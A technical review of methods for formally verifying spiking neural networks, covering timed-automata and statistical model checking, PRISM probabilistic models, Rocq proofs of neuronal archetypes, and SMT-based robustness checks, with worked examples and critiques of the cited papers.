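Locations contribute least to the size of the state space. In Ciatto's diamond, the four neurons and the generator have three locations each and the consumer has two, which gives 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations.

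Clock readings are real numbers, so timed automata have infinitely many states. Uppaal therefore groups readings into zones, which are sets defined by a few inequalities, such as 1 ≤ t₁ ≤ 2 and t₁ − t₂ ≤ 1. All the readings in a zone allow the same future moves, so the checker can treat them together. It stores each zone as a table of bounds on individual clocks and on the differences between pairs of clocks. The diamond has six clocks, so its table has 7 × 7 entries. A network of 100 neurons with one generator and one consumer needs 103 × 103, or more than 10,000. In the worst case, the number of zones also grows exponentially with the number of clocks. De Maria and colleagues note that automata with a single ticking clock would have been enough for their discrete model, but they knew of no tool that supported them.

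Stored potentials can be the largest factor in the number of states. If the neuron with weight 600, threshold 1000 and leak factor 1/2 may or may not receive an input spike in each period, its potential can have 2 values below the threshold after one period, 4 after two, 7 after three and 441 after ten. Four such neurons with independent inputs have 441⁴, or about 38 billion, combinations of potentials after ten periods.

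A better choice of scale can remove most of this. Multiplying the original values by 5 instead of 1000 gives a weight of 3 and a threshold of 5, which are still exact. The potential then has only five possible values below the threshold, so four neurons have 625 combinations. For this neuron, rounding down after each halving gives the same whole number as rounding down once at the end, so the small model fires at the same times as the exact one. The same holds whenever the leak factor is one divided by a whole number. With a leak factor such as 0.9, rounding errors build up, and the engineer has to choose between accuracy and a small model.

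Uppaal also does not allow a query to nest one "on every run" or "on some run" operator inside another, except in the "leads to" form. De Maria and colleagues would like to express that a neuron eventually starts to fire periodically and continues forever, but this needs a nested formula, so they would have to use another checker. Setting a deadline for the pattern to begin avoids the nesting but makes the requirement stronger.

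### Adding the plant

To check a closed loop, the engineer adds the plant as another automaton. Clocks cannot model the plant's differential equations, so the automaton stores the plant's state in integer variables and updates them at fixed intervals.

For a car following another car, a minimal plant automaton stores the gap g in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second, and sets g := g − v once a second. Each spike from the controller's braking neuron lowers v by 1. Another automaton represents the car ahead and can raise v by 1 at any moment, subject to a rate limit. The safety property is AG(g > 0), which means the cars never touch.

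With gaps of 0 to 100 metres and closing speeds of −10 to 10 metres per second, this plant has 2,121 possible states, and each can combine with every state of the network. Steps of 0.1 in both variables raise the number to 201,201. Coarser steps reduce the number of states but make the rounding harder to justify. Rounding the gap down places the cars closer together in the model than they really are, but this is not necessarily cautious, because the controller also receives the smaller gap and may brake earlier than it would on the road.

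Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023), in *Model Based Verification of Spiking Neural Networks in Cyber Physical Systems*, aim to handle both richer neurons and complete controllers. They propose a way to translate any spiking neuron into networks of timed automata, and they apply it to a neuron model that Izhikevich designed. They report formally verifying all 20 characteristic responses and describe this as a first.

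Izhikevich's neuron has a potential v and a second variable u, which holds the neuron back after it has been active. In the usual form,

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I and du/dt = k₁(k₂v − u)

where I is the input. When v reaches 30 millivolts the neuron fires, v returns to k₃ and u rises by k₄. As *Izhikevich model* (2024) explains, k₁ sets how quickly u recovers and k₂ how strongly it follows v. For tonic spiking, Open Source Brain, an online collection of neuron models, uses the values 0.02, 0.2, −65 and 6.

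Because u keeps its value across a spike, the neuron has the memory that the LIF neuron lacks. With suitable constants, for example, u builds up over the first few spikes and widens the gaps between them. One model with different constants can therefore replace the separate extensions in the table, but it has many more states. If v spans 120 millivolts and u spans 30, both in steps of 0.1, one neuron has 360,000 combinations of v and u. Each of the 20 responses concerns one neuron, so checking them is a far smaller task than checking a network of such neurons.

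Pradhan and colleagues also build two controllers from spiking neurons. One is a PID controller, the most common kind in industry, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The other controls a car that follows another. According to the paper's abstract, they "attempt static model checking and statistical verification" of the automata for both. Static model checking is exhaustive. The abstract does not identify which properties were checked exhaustively and which statistically, give network sizes or run times, or mention a model of the plant. These omissions matter to anyone citing the work as evidence that either controller is safe, because the two methods give very different guarantees.

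### What a statistical result guarantees

An exhaustive check can run out of memory before it reaches an answer. Statistical model checking avoids this by counting how often the property holds across many random runs of the model. *Statistical Model Checking of a Dynamic Vehicle Platoon* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2026) uses Uppaal's statistical mode on a system without spiking neurons, a convoy of vehicles, because its complexity and randomness make traditional model checking difficult.

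The result is an estimate with a stated precision. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For a precision of 0.05 and a confidence of 95 percent, N is 738. For a precision of 0.01 it is 18,445. The size of the network does not appear in the formula. A larger network makes each run slower, but it does not increase the number of runs, and this is why the method still works when an exhaustive check cannot finish.

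If all 738 runs end without a collision, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a collision in one run is below about 0.4 percent. If each run represents a minute of driving, this still allows one collision in roughly four hours. A fault with a one-in-a-million probability per run would go unnoticed in 738 runs more than 99.9 percent of the time. The method can give good evidence that collisions are rare, but it is unsound (as defined in the first section) for proving that the cars never collide.

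The estimate also depends on probabilities that the exhaustive model did not need. A generator that can spike at any time after a minimum gap now needs a probability distribution over those times. Uppaal's statistical mode uses a uniform distribution if the model sets an upper limit on the delay, and otherwise an exponential distribution whose rate the user supplies. Changing that rate can change the estimate. An input pattern that causes a crash may be so unlikely under the chosen distribution that the simulations never include it, even if a faulty sensor would produce it all the time.

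Every run also has to stop, so the result covers only a limited period of model time, such as a minute or an hour, whereas an exhaustive check of AG(g > 0) has no such limit.

In exchange, the statistical mode accepts richer models. It can simulate differential equations and decimal numbers directly, so an engineer does not have to convert a model of a car or a pendulum into a table of integers. An engineer can also use both methods on one controller, checking the network exhaustively against a simple, pessimistic plant and statistically against a realistic one. Where the neurons themselves fire at random, a model checker can calculate probabilities from the model's full set of states instead of estimating them by sampling. *Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) translates small circuits of such neurons for PRISM, a model checker that works this way.

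## Probabilistic models and machine-checked proofs for small circuits

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM suit small circuits of neurons that fire at random. If the neurons are deterministic, a proof assistant can check a proof that covers runs of any length and all weights that meet the stated conditions.

### A neuron that fires at random

*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) adds two features of biological neurons to the LIF neuron, a gradual threshold and a two-stage recovery. The neuron never fires when its potential is far below the threshold and always fires when it is far above. In between, the probability of firing rises with the potential in steps. After a spike, the neuron enters an absolute refractory period, in which it cannot fire and its potential stays at zero. In the relative refractory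 period that follows, it fires with its usual probability multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1.

They translate this neuron into a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a finite set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. In a small example, a neuron has a threshold of 10, a leak factor of 0 and one input of weight 10, which receives a spike at every step. The neuron fires with probability 0.8 when its potential is exactly at the threshold, its absolute period lasts one step, its relative period lasts two, and α is 0.5.

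| State | Probability of firing | Next state if it fires | Next state if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | – | Relative 1 |
| Relative 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Absolute | Relative 2 |
| Relative 2 | 0.4 | Absolute | Normal |
| Normal | 0.8 | Absolute | Normal |

Between two spikes, the neuron spends on average 1 step in the first state, 1 in the second, 0.6 in the third and 0.36/0.8 = 0.45 in the last, so it fires once every 3.05 steps. PRISM does this kind of calculation for much larger chains.

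When the leak factor is nonzero, each state must also record the potential, so the chain grows quickly. The PRISM model of Yao and colleagues stores the potential as an integer from −500 to 500. With refractory lengths of 2 and 5, the defaults in their simulator code, the variables of one neuron have 108,108 combinations and those of two neurons have about 11.7 billion, though the network can reach only some of these.

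One of their test circuits has two neurons that inhibit each other under constant input. They ask PRISM for

P=?[F G(y₂ = 0 ∧ F(y₁ = 1))]

where F means "eventually" and y₁ and y₂ are the outputs. This is the probability that, from some step on, neuron 2 stays silent while neuron 1 keeps firing. PRISM found it to be 1.0 in 372 milliseconds. Uppaal does not accept such nested queries. If the two neurons were identical, each would be equally likely to win, so a probability of 1 means that the chosen parameters already favour neuron 1.

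In another circuit, neurons 1 and 2 both excite neuron 3. PRISM confirmed in one millisecond that, with probability 1, neuron 3 never fires if neurons 1 and 2 never fire at the same step. But this property would hold whatever neuron 3 did if neurons 1 and 2 were certain to fire at the same step eventually, as two neurons that fire at random under constant input usually are. An engineer can check for this by first using PRISM to compute the probability that neurons 1 and 2 never fire together.

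### A contract between two neurons

Checking neurons separately would avoid multiplying their numbers of states together. An assume/guarantee contract states what a component guarantees if its input meets an assumption. Two contracts combine if one component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption. Despite their paper's title, Yao and colleagues leave such contracts to future work, partly because PRISM does not support them directly. The neuron in the table can show what such a contract would involve.

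The contract for this neuron (neuron 1) assumes an input spike at every step. It guarantees that the neuron never fires on two consecutive steps and that, from any state, it fires within four steps with probability at least 0.928. The worst case is just after a spike, when the probability of staying silent for four steps is 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072.

Neuron 2 receives neuron 1's spikes one step later. It has the same weight, threshold and leak factor, but its only refractory period is one absolute step. Its contract assumes that input spikes never arrive on consecutive steps, and guarantees that each input spike makes the neuron fire immediately with probability 0.8. Without the assumption, a spike could arrive during the refractory step and have no effect.

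Neuron 1 never fires on consecutive steps, so the contracts can be combined. The 0.8 holds whatever happened earlier, so the probabilities can be multiplied, and neuron 2 fires within five steps with probability at least 0.928 × 0.8 = 0.742. A joint calculation for both neurons, starting just after neuron 1 spikes and counting only its next four steps, gives 0.768. The combined contracts give a lower figure because they leave out the chance that neuron 1 fires twice.

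If neuron 2 also had neuron 1's relative refractory period, a spike could arrive while neuron 2 was still recovering. The best guarantee per spike would then be 0.4, and the combined figure would fall to 0.371.

### Merging states, exactly or approximately

Merging states also keeps the chain small. Merging two states does not change the answer to any query in the probabilistic logic if the states have the same firing probability and, for every input, the same probability of moving to each merged group. In a network with many different weights, however, few potentials can be merged this way.

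Zandian Jazi and colleagues therefore round the weights first, as described earlier, so that each potential has only a few possible values. The result is a different model, and the probabilities calculated from it are not exact. Nor does their theorem bound the error in those probabilities. It bounds only how far the input must be from the threshold for the rounded neuron to make the same decision. For a neuron with m inputs, weights of at most 100 in size and rounding to the range −W to W, the decisions agree if the weighted input is

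at least 100(m/2 + 1)/W above the threshold, or more than 100m/(2W) below it.

With two inputs, W = 3 and a threshold of 100, the guarantee does not cover any input sum between about 67 and 167. W must be at least 20 to preserve every decision to fire where the input sum exceeds the threshold by 10 or more, and a W that large loses much of the reduction.

The theorem also considers only the input at one step and ignores the stored potential. Suppose a neuron has weight 80, threshold 100 and leak factor 0.3, fires exactly when it reaches its threshold, and receives a spike at every step. Its potential is 80 at the first step and 0.3 × 80 + 80 = 104 at the second, so it fires every second step. With W = 3, the weight becomes 2 and the threshold 3. The potential is 2 after the first step and stays there, because the leaked part, 0.6, rounds down to 0. The theorem applies because a single input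 of 80 is far enough below the threshold, but only the first model ever fires.

Another theorem states that a rounded neuron below its threshold never fires again once input stops. The proof assumes that only a potential at or above the threshold can cause a spike. The tool also allows graded firing probabilities below the threshold. With these, a neuron could still fire while its potential decays, but it would stop firing once the potential reached zero.

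The table shows how many states the chains can actually reach.

| Network | Original weights, no refractory period | Original weights, both refractory periods | Rounded, W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Chain of two | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| Chain of three | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| Chain of four | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |
| Diamond of five | 1,511 | out of memory | 98 |

Zandian Jazi and colleagues report that the number of states falls by a factor of about 17 per neuron, or roughly 89,500 for a chain of four. This counts every combination of the variables, including those the network never reaches. The number of reachable states for the same chain falls from 6,917 to 88, a factor of about 79. They estimate that with 2 gigabytes of memory and both refractory periods, rounding lets PRISM handle chains of up to eight neurons instead of four. They give no run times and leave networks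 with feedback to future work.

### Archetypes and their theorems

In *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025) use a proof assistant to verify deterministic circuits. They study seven archetypes, small circuits that they regard as the building blocks of larger ones. Their LIF neuron works in discrete steps, and its potential starts at zero and resets to zero. Its weights are exact fractions between −1 and 1.

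Below, θ is the threshold and λ the leak factor of the first neuron in a loop, and s is the net input to that neuron while the other neuron inhibits it.

| Archetype | Theorem | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple series: each neuron excites the next | neuron k repeats the circuit's input k steps later | each weight is at least the receiving neuron's threshold |
| Series with multiple outputs: the same chain, observed at every neuron | the same | the same |
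| Parallel composition: one neuron excites several others | the others repeat the input two steps later | the same |
| Positive loop: two neurons excite each other | with no input spike, both stay silent; after a single one, they fire in turn forever; after two in a row, both end up firing at every step | the same; no earlier input spikes |
| Negative loop: the first neuron excites the second, which inhibits it | each neuron fires for two steps and rests for two | constant input; excitatory weights at least the thresholds; s ≥ 0 and (1 + λ)s < θ |
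| Inhibition: one neuron inhibits another | none | – |
| Contralateral inhibition: two neurons inhibit each other | the first fires at every step; the second fires once and never again | constant input to both; the first reaches its threshold even when inhibited; the second reaches its threshold alone, but its net input is zero or less when inhibited |

The assumptions limit how useful some of these theorems are to an engineer. In contralateral inhibition, the weights determine the winner in advance. Two identical neurons with input weight 1, inhibitory weight −1 and threshold 1 fire together at every second step, so neither ever wins. The theorem on two consecutive spikes in a positive loop, by contrast, holds for any later input, so if such a loop drove a motor, no later input to the loop could switch the motor off.

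Bahrami and colleagues also prove theorems about single neurons. A neuron with only inhibitory inputs never fires. A neuron with one input never fires more often than that input does. If the input's weight is at least the threshold, the neuron is a "delayer", which repeats the input one step later. If the weight is lower, the neuron is a "filter", which never fires on two consecutive steps. The filter theorem depends on the reset to zero. With reset by subtraction, the neuron of weight 0.8 in the earlier table fires on four consecutive steps.

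### An induction over time

The proof for the delayer is short enough to give in full. Let x(t) be 1 if a spike reaches the neuron at step t, and y(t) be 1 if the neuron fires then. The weight w satisfies w ≥ θ > 0. We want to show that y(t) = x(t) at every step after the start. Since a spike takes one step to travel, this would mean that the neuron repeats the source's output one step later.

The claim alone does not limit the potential left over from earlier steps, so the induction also needs the fact that, after every step, the neuron has either just fired or has a potential of zero.

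At step 0 the potential is zero, so the fact holds. Suppose it holds at step t. Nothing then carries over to step t + 1, because the neuron either resets or has no potential left to leak. Its new potential is therefore

p(t+1) = w·x(t+1)

If a spike arrives, the potential is w, which is at least θ, and the neuron fires. If no spike arrives, the potential is zero and the neuron does not fire. In both cases y(t+1) = x(t+1), and the additional fact holds again.

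In Rocq, the inputs form a list, so the proof has one case for an empty list and one for adding an input to a list of any length. Together these cover every possible run. Bahrami and colleagues then use a second induction, over a neuron's position in the series. If neuron k repeats the input after k steps, neuron k + 1 repeats it after k + 1 steps. The theorem therefore holds for a series of any length, without any search through states.

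### The same circuits under a model checker

In *Modelling and Formal Verification of Neuronal Archetypes Coupling* (2017), De Maria, L'Yvonnet and colleagues had studied all of these archetypes except the positive loop. They wrote the circuits in Lustre, a language in which every variable takes a new value at each discrete step. For each property they added an observer, a small program that outputs "false" if the property fails, and used the model checker Kind 2 to check whether this could ever happen. They found the same delayers and filters, and the same rhythm of two steps on and two off in the negative loop. To keep the model finite, they made each neuron ignore inputs older than a fixed number of steps.

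The model checker Kind 2 can prove properties for runs of any length. As *On the use of formal methods to model and verify neuronal archetypes* (De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) explains, it relies on k-induction, which checks that a property holds for the first k steps and that any k consecutive steps with the property are followed by another. Bahrami and colleagues' claim that model checkers cannot handle inputs of arbitrary length therefore seems too strong, but they are right that model checkers work only for given ranges of parameters. Rocq's clearer advantage is that a single theorem can cover every suitable weight and a series with any number of neurons.

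### Combining circuits

Bahrami and colleagues prove that a neuron inside a larger circuit behaves as it would alone when it receives the same inputs, so all their single-neuron theorems apply there too. An engineer can therefore analyze a circuit without feedback one neuron at a time, from input to output, adding up the delays.

Filters are less simple because their order matters. With threshold 1 and leak factor 0.7, a neuron of weight 0.6 fires every second step under constant input, and a neuron of weight 0.58 fires every third step. If the first feeds the second, the second fires every sixth step. In the reverse order, the neuron of weight 0.6 receives a spike every third step, so its potential stays below 0.6/(1 − 0.7³), or about 0.91, and it never fires. De Maria, L’Yvonnet and colleagues report the same effect.

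Feedback can break the composition. In a positive loop of two neurons, each neuron's contract could require it to fire one step after the other does. These contracts don't guarantee that the neurons keep firing, because with no input both stay silent and neither contract is violated. Using each neuron's firing to justify the other's would be circular. Induction over time avoids this circularity because each neuron's behavior at one step depends only on earlier steps, but it needs a known starting state and a statement about the whole loop.

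Even adding a delayer to a loop can invalidate a theorem about it. Consider a negative loop with threshold 1, leak factor 0.9, input weight 1 and inhibitory weight −0.5. The weights sum to s = 0.5 and (1 + λ)s = 0.95, so the theorem applies and the first neuron fires for two steps and rests for two. With a further delayer between the two neurons, the first neuron fires for three steps but rests for only two, rather than three. Its potential under inhibition rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 1.355, so it fires on the third inhibited step. This difference could matter if the loop sets the gait of a walking robot. The longer loop needs the stricter condition (1 + λ + λ²)s < θ and a new proof.

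Bahrami and colleagues leave the composition of whole circuits to future work, in which they plan to cover both connecting one circuit to the next and replacing a neuron with a circuit. Engineers can already check a particular combination with Kind 2, and De Maria, Bahrami and colleagues used it to check combinations including a series inside a negative loop.

According to the same paper, theorem proving takes more human effort than model checking, but it gives no figures. The publication dates give a rough idea of the effort. The first Rocq proofs about single-input neurons and the simple series appeared in 2018, Bahrami (2021) wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, and the paper covering six archetypes followed in 2025. Part of that work went into a reusable library of definitions and lemmas, so later proofs should take less time. A trained controller would still be much harder to verify,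 because its neurons typically have many inputs, with both positive and negative weights, and most of the archetype theorems require weights that reach the threshold on their own.

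## Encoding a network for an SMT solver, and what the search costs

Unlike the archetype theorems, an SMT solver puts no conditions on the weights, so it can check a trained network as it stands. However, the search can take days, and each proof covers only that network over a fixed number of time steps, usually only for inputs close to one example.

### From a network to constraints

In *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues encoded spiking networks for Z3, a widely used SMT solver from Microsoft Research. They tested the approach on two standard classification tasks, iris flowers and MNIST handwritten digits. Their constraints use linear real arithmetic, which allows variables to be added together and multiplied by constants, but not multiplied by each other. A trained network fits this restriction because its weights are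 constants.

For neuron i at step t, let vᵢ(t) be the potential before the threshold test, xᵢ(t) the spike output (0 or 1), and pᵢ(t) the potential after any reset. A rate-coded classifier made of LIF neurons that reset to zero has the following constraints.

| Part | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Starting state | pᵢ(0) = 0 |
| Potential update | vᵢ(t) = λpᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ(t) |
| Threshold test | either xᵢ(t) = 1 and vᵢ(t) ≥ θ, or xᵢ(t) = 0 and vᵢ(t) < θ |
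| Reset | if xᵢ(t) = 1 then pᵢ(t) = 0, otherwise pᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) |
| Permitted perturbations | Σ\|xₙ(t) − x̂ₙ(t)\| ≤ Δ, summed over all inputs n and steps t |
| Negated property | for some output k ≠ y, Σₜ xₖ(t) ≥ Σₜ x_y(t) |

Here x̂ is the original input and y is the network's original decision. The perturbation row is linear because x̂ is known, so the absolute value is xₙ(t) where the original input has no spike and 1 − xₙ(t) where it has one. For a neuron that resets by subtraction, only the reset row changes, to pᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) − θxᵢ(t).

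If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no permitted input changes the decision, so the decision is proven robust up to distance Δ. The next section covers similar constraints that Gupta and colleagues write for a MILP solver.

A small network shows why this can be faster than trying every input. Suppose input A excites output Y and input B excites output Z, each with weight 0.6. The threshold is 1, there is no leak, and the outputs reset to zero. Over four steps A spikes every time and B never does, so Y fires at steps 2 and 4, Z stays silent, and the decision is Y. With Δ = 2 there are 37 permitted inputs, but two cases settle the question:

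- If Y never fires, at most one of A's four spikes can remain, which takes three flips.
- If Y fires, Z has to fire as well to tie or win. That takes two new spikes on B, which uses up both flips. A is then unchanged and Y fires twice, while Z fires only once.

Neither case produces a counterexample, so the decision is robust. With Δ = 3 it is not robust, because adding two spikes on B and removing one on A gives each output one spike, and a tie counts as a failure.

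Z3 works in a similar way on larger networks. It tentatively picks a spike or silence for some neurons and checks whether the linear constraints can still hold. When they can't, it records which choices caused the conflict and never tries that combination again. A network with 20 hidden and 10 output neurons has 150 threshold tests over five steps, so there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of spikes and silences. How many of these Z3 can skip varies widely between networks.

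### Encoding only the first spike

Seong and colleagues reduce the number of combinations by using temporal coding, in which each input spikes once and brighter pixels spike earlier. The solver then needs only one spike time s for each neuron, instead of a 0 or 1 at every step. Steps run from 0 to T − 1, and layer 1 is the first hidden layer.

| Constraint | Content |
|---|---|
| ξ₁ | a neuron in layer l spikes no earlier than step l and no later than step T − 1 |
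| ξ₂ | every potential is zero at step 0 |
| ξ₃ | from step 1, the potential at step t is the total weight of the neurons in the previous layer with s ≤ t |
| ξ₄ | a flag is true at step t if the potential reached the threshold before t |
| ξ₅ | the neuron spikes at step t exactly when its potential first reached the threshold at step t − 1 |
| ξ₆ | a neuron that has not reached the threshold in time spikes at step T − 1 |
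| ξ₇ | the input spike times move by at most Δ steps in total |
| ξ₈ | the chosen output spikes strictly before every other output |

The solver receives ξ₁ to ξ₇ together with the negation of ξ₈. The constraints contain no reset because they don't depend on anything after a neuron's first spike.

Because of this simplification, the encoding is sound only for networks in which each neuron can spike at most once, or in which later spikes have no effect. ξ₃ counts each neuron in the previous layer once, but Seong and colleagues note that hidden and output neurons can spike several times. Suppose a hidden neuron excites an output neuron with weight 0.6, and the output neuron's threshold is 1. If the hidden neuron spikes twice, the output neuron fires in the real network but not in the constraints.

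ξ₆ gives every silent neuron an artificial spike at the last step. In a hidden layer this is harmless, because the spike comes too late to influence an output. Among the outputs, it means that the constraints cannot distinguish a neuron that fires at the last step from one that never fires.

With T = 5, the setting of the main comparison, the printed constraints allow a decision to be robust only if the chosen output spikes at step 3 and no other output does. A hidden neuron can reach its threshold at step 1 at the earliest, so it can spike from step 2, and an output can spike from step 3. Step 4 is already the default for neurons that never reach the threshold.

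### How long the solver takes

Seong and colleagues compared the two codings on 14 test images from MNIST and 14 from FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They used five steps and a distance of 1 (one flipped or shifted spike). They also tried direct enumeration, which runs the network on every permitted input without a solver. The times below are means in seconds.

| Images and hidden neurons | Rate coding, SMT | Temporal coding, SMT | Temporal coding, enumeration |
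|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 14 not robust (3,657) | 11 robust (2,660), 3 not (1,616) | 11 robust (0.161), 3 not (0.089) |
| MNIST, 20 | 12 not robust (46,000), 2 timeouts | 12 robust (17,000), 2 not (10,000) | 12 robust (0.168), 2 not (0.001) |
| FashionMNIST, 10 | 1 not robust (97,000), 13 timeouts | 3 robust (3,074), 11 not (1,716) | 3 robust (0.184), 11 not (0.004) |
| FashionMNIST, 20 | 1 not robust (73,000), 13 timeouts | 5 robust (14,000), 9 not (10,000) | 5 robust (0.172), 9 not (0.009) |

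The solver proved none of the 56 rate-coded decisions robust, so there are no rate-coded proofs to compare with the temporal-coded ones. It found counterexamples for 28 and ran out of time on the other 28 after about two or three days. On MNIST, it found counterexamples 2.3 times faster with temporal coding than with rate coding for networks with 10 hidden neurons, and 4.6 times faster for those with 20. The gap looks larger on FashionMNIST, but each rate-coding figure there comes from one image.

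Even these ratios compare networks that differ in accuracy. With 10 hidden neurons, the rate-coded network classified 52 percent of images correctly and the temporal-coded one 59 percent. With 20, the figures were 61 and 79 percent. The solver generally finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists, so the share of robust images also affects the average time.

Doubling the hidden neurons made the MNIST proofs about six times slower. Adding time steps was worse, because the solver's time grew exponentially between five and eight steps. Seong and colleagues had not expected this growth with temporal coding.

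### Is the set of perturbations exponentially smaller?

Seong and colleagues attribute the speed of temporal coding to a smaller set of permitted inputs. They state a theorem that for T ≥ 8 this set is exponentially smaller than the one for rate coding. The comparison above used T = 5, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem also lets Δ grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and the gap is then exponential. If every change is allowed, a rate-coded input has 2⁵ = 32 possible spike patterns over five steps, while an input that spikes once has five. Each additional input multiplies the ratio by 6.4. The printed proof divides one upper bound by another, which does not establish the claim. But a robustness check normally fixes Δ in advance.

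With a fixed Δ and N inputs, there are about (NT)^Δ/Δ! ways to flip Δ spikes. To shift spikes, one mostly picks Δ different inputs and a direction for each, which gives about (2N)^Δ/Δ! ways. The ratio is therefore close to

(T/2)^Δ

and does not depend on the number of inputs.

Seong and colleagues never state the number of input neurons, N. Their theoretical analysis uses N = 10, but this appears to be the number of hidden neurons. MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so one input neuron per pixel gives N = 784. The run times support this value. In their larger enumeration runs, robust cases took about 280 to 450 times longer at distance 2 than at distance 1. Between those distances, the number of shifted inputs grows by a factor of roughly N/2 to N, depending on how many spikes can move both ways. That factor is 392 to 784 for 784 input neurons, but at most 10 for ten.

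The table gives the number of changed inputs at exactly each distance, with 784 inputs and five steps.

| Distance | Flipped spikes | Shifted spikes, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,920 | 1,568 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.7 million | 1.2 million | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 billion | 640 million | 15.6 |

The counts of shifts are upper limits because a spike at the first or last step can move in only one direction. This applies to most pixels in an MNIST image, since most are black. If it applied to all of them, there would be 784 shifts at distance 1 and the ratio would be 5. The advantage in the experiments is therefore a factor of 2.5 to 5. By the theorem's formula, a network with five steps and 784 inputs would need a Δ of about 200 before temporal coding had an advantage.

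The hidden layer may account for more of the speed. Over five steps, a rate-coded hidden neuron has 32 possible spike trains, while ξ₁ limits a temporal-coded one to four spike times. For 20 hidden neurons, that gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations with rate coding and at most 2⁴⁰ with temporal coding. No experiment has separated this effect from the differences in training and accuracy, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

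### Trying every input

At distance 1, there are few enough shifted inputs to test them all without a solver. Enumeration proved the 11 robust MNIST decisions in an average of 0.16 seconds each, over 16,000 times faster than Z3. It is sound and complete for the inputs it lists. Because it runs the network itself, it avoids encoding errors and accounts for rounding on the machine used.

Seong and colleagues could therefore check much larger networks. With 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, a proof took about 5 seconds at distance 1 and 1,750 seconds at distance 2. All 14 images were robust at both distances. The time grew roughly linearly with the number of steps and hidden neurons, rather than exponentially.

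Based on the 1,750 seconds, a proof at distance 3 would still take five to eleven days per image, and one at distance 4 would take years. Running the network on many processors at once would help, but each further step of distance multiplies the work by several hundred.

Another flaw in the printed algorithm is that it generates only inputs at exactly distance Δ, so a run with Δ = 2 never tests the shift of one spike by one step. Running it for every smaller distance as well fixes this and adds almost no time.

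Enumeration needs a finite list of inputs, which is the more serious limit for controllers. The butterfly-like robot described earlier feeds motion-sensor readings into its network as continuous currents, so no list could include every possible value. An SMT solver can treat such a reading as a variable with lower and upper bounds.

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) applies enumeration to a network with 3.3 million parameters. The inputs are 100 recordings of spoken commands, each stored as spike counts in 5-millisecond bins. Dikmen moved one count at a time to a neighbouring bin and ran the network on every resulting input, 725,070 in all. The network classified 84 of the original recordings correctly. For 13 of these, at least one move made the answer wrong, and the other 71 are proven robust against any single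 move.

Random testing could easily have missed the problem, since five recordings accounted for 93 percent of the harmful moves. Average accuracy under a randomly chosen move rose slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 percent, because some moves corrected wrong answers. Testing moves in order of their estimated effect did not help much. A search using one such ordering had to cover 73 percent of the moves around the correctly classified recordings to find all 13 vulnerable recordings.

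Dikmen also found that changing the order of recordings within a batch altered the network's labels for 531 of 9,981 validation recordings, because the implementation let recordings in the same batch influence one another. The main enumeration avoided this by processing one recording at a time. Its proofs apply to the network run that way, and only to moves of a single count. They do not cover attacks that retime many spikes at once, which a later section discusses.

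### Sigma-delta networks

Many robots process video, in which one frame closely resembles the next. A sigma-delta network saves work by sending only changes. Each neuron adds the incoming weighted changes to a running total (the "sigma" part), computes its output from that total, and sends the difference from its previous output (the "delta" part). The messages are numbers of varying size, not all-or-nothing spikes.

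Das (2025), in *Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks*, encodes these networks for Z3. At every frame t, four steps link a neuron's value to the next neuron's output:

- r(t) is the value rounded to the nearest whole number.
- d(t) = r(t) − r(t−1) is the change it sends.
- y(t) = y(t−1) + Σ w·d(t) + b is the receiving neuron's running total, where b is a constant called the bias.
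- The receiving neuron outputs y(t) if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

All variables start at zero. The network classifies each frame, and the most frequent class becomes its answer for the whole sequence. A perturbation may change at most Δ frames, at most δ values within each of those frames, and each value by at most ε. These limits suit a camera that drops frames or has a few faulty pixels better than a single limit on the total change would.

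Das tested ten sequences of similar MNIST digits in each setting, with a limit of one hour per check.

| Perturbation | Frames | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 40 percent of frames blanked | 16 | all ten decided, in about 340 seconds on average |
| up to 30 percent of frames blanked | 32 | 2 counterexamples, 8 timeouts |
| 20 percent of frames, 25 percent of their pixels, each by up to 40 percent | 4 | 1 counterexample, 9 timeouts |
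| the same | 8 | all ten robust, in about 2,600 seconds on average |
| limited changes to some pixels in some frames | 16 or 32 | timeouts throughout |

Some of the robust verdicts mean little because Das rounds fractions of a frame to whole frames, and 10 percent of a four-frame sequence apparently rounds to zero. The run times fit this reading. In the tests with limited pixel changes, the solver took about 221 seconds at the 10 percent setting, however large those changes were. Das does not report the sizes of the hidden layers, so these times show little about how the method scales with network size.

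A simpler method may be available for this version of the network. When we add up the changes from the first frame to frame t, all the earlier values cancel, and the running total becomes

y(t) = Σ w·r(t) + t·b

The total depends only on the current frame and its position in the sequence, so altering one frame cannot affect the network's vote on any other. The query over the whole sequence therefore splits into a much smaller query for each frame, followed by a count of votes. If the network votes for one digit on 12 of 16 frames and for another on the remaining 4, changing two frames leaves the first digit ahead by at least 10 to 6, so no solver is needed.

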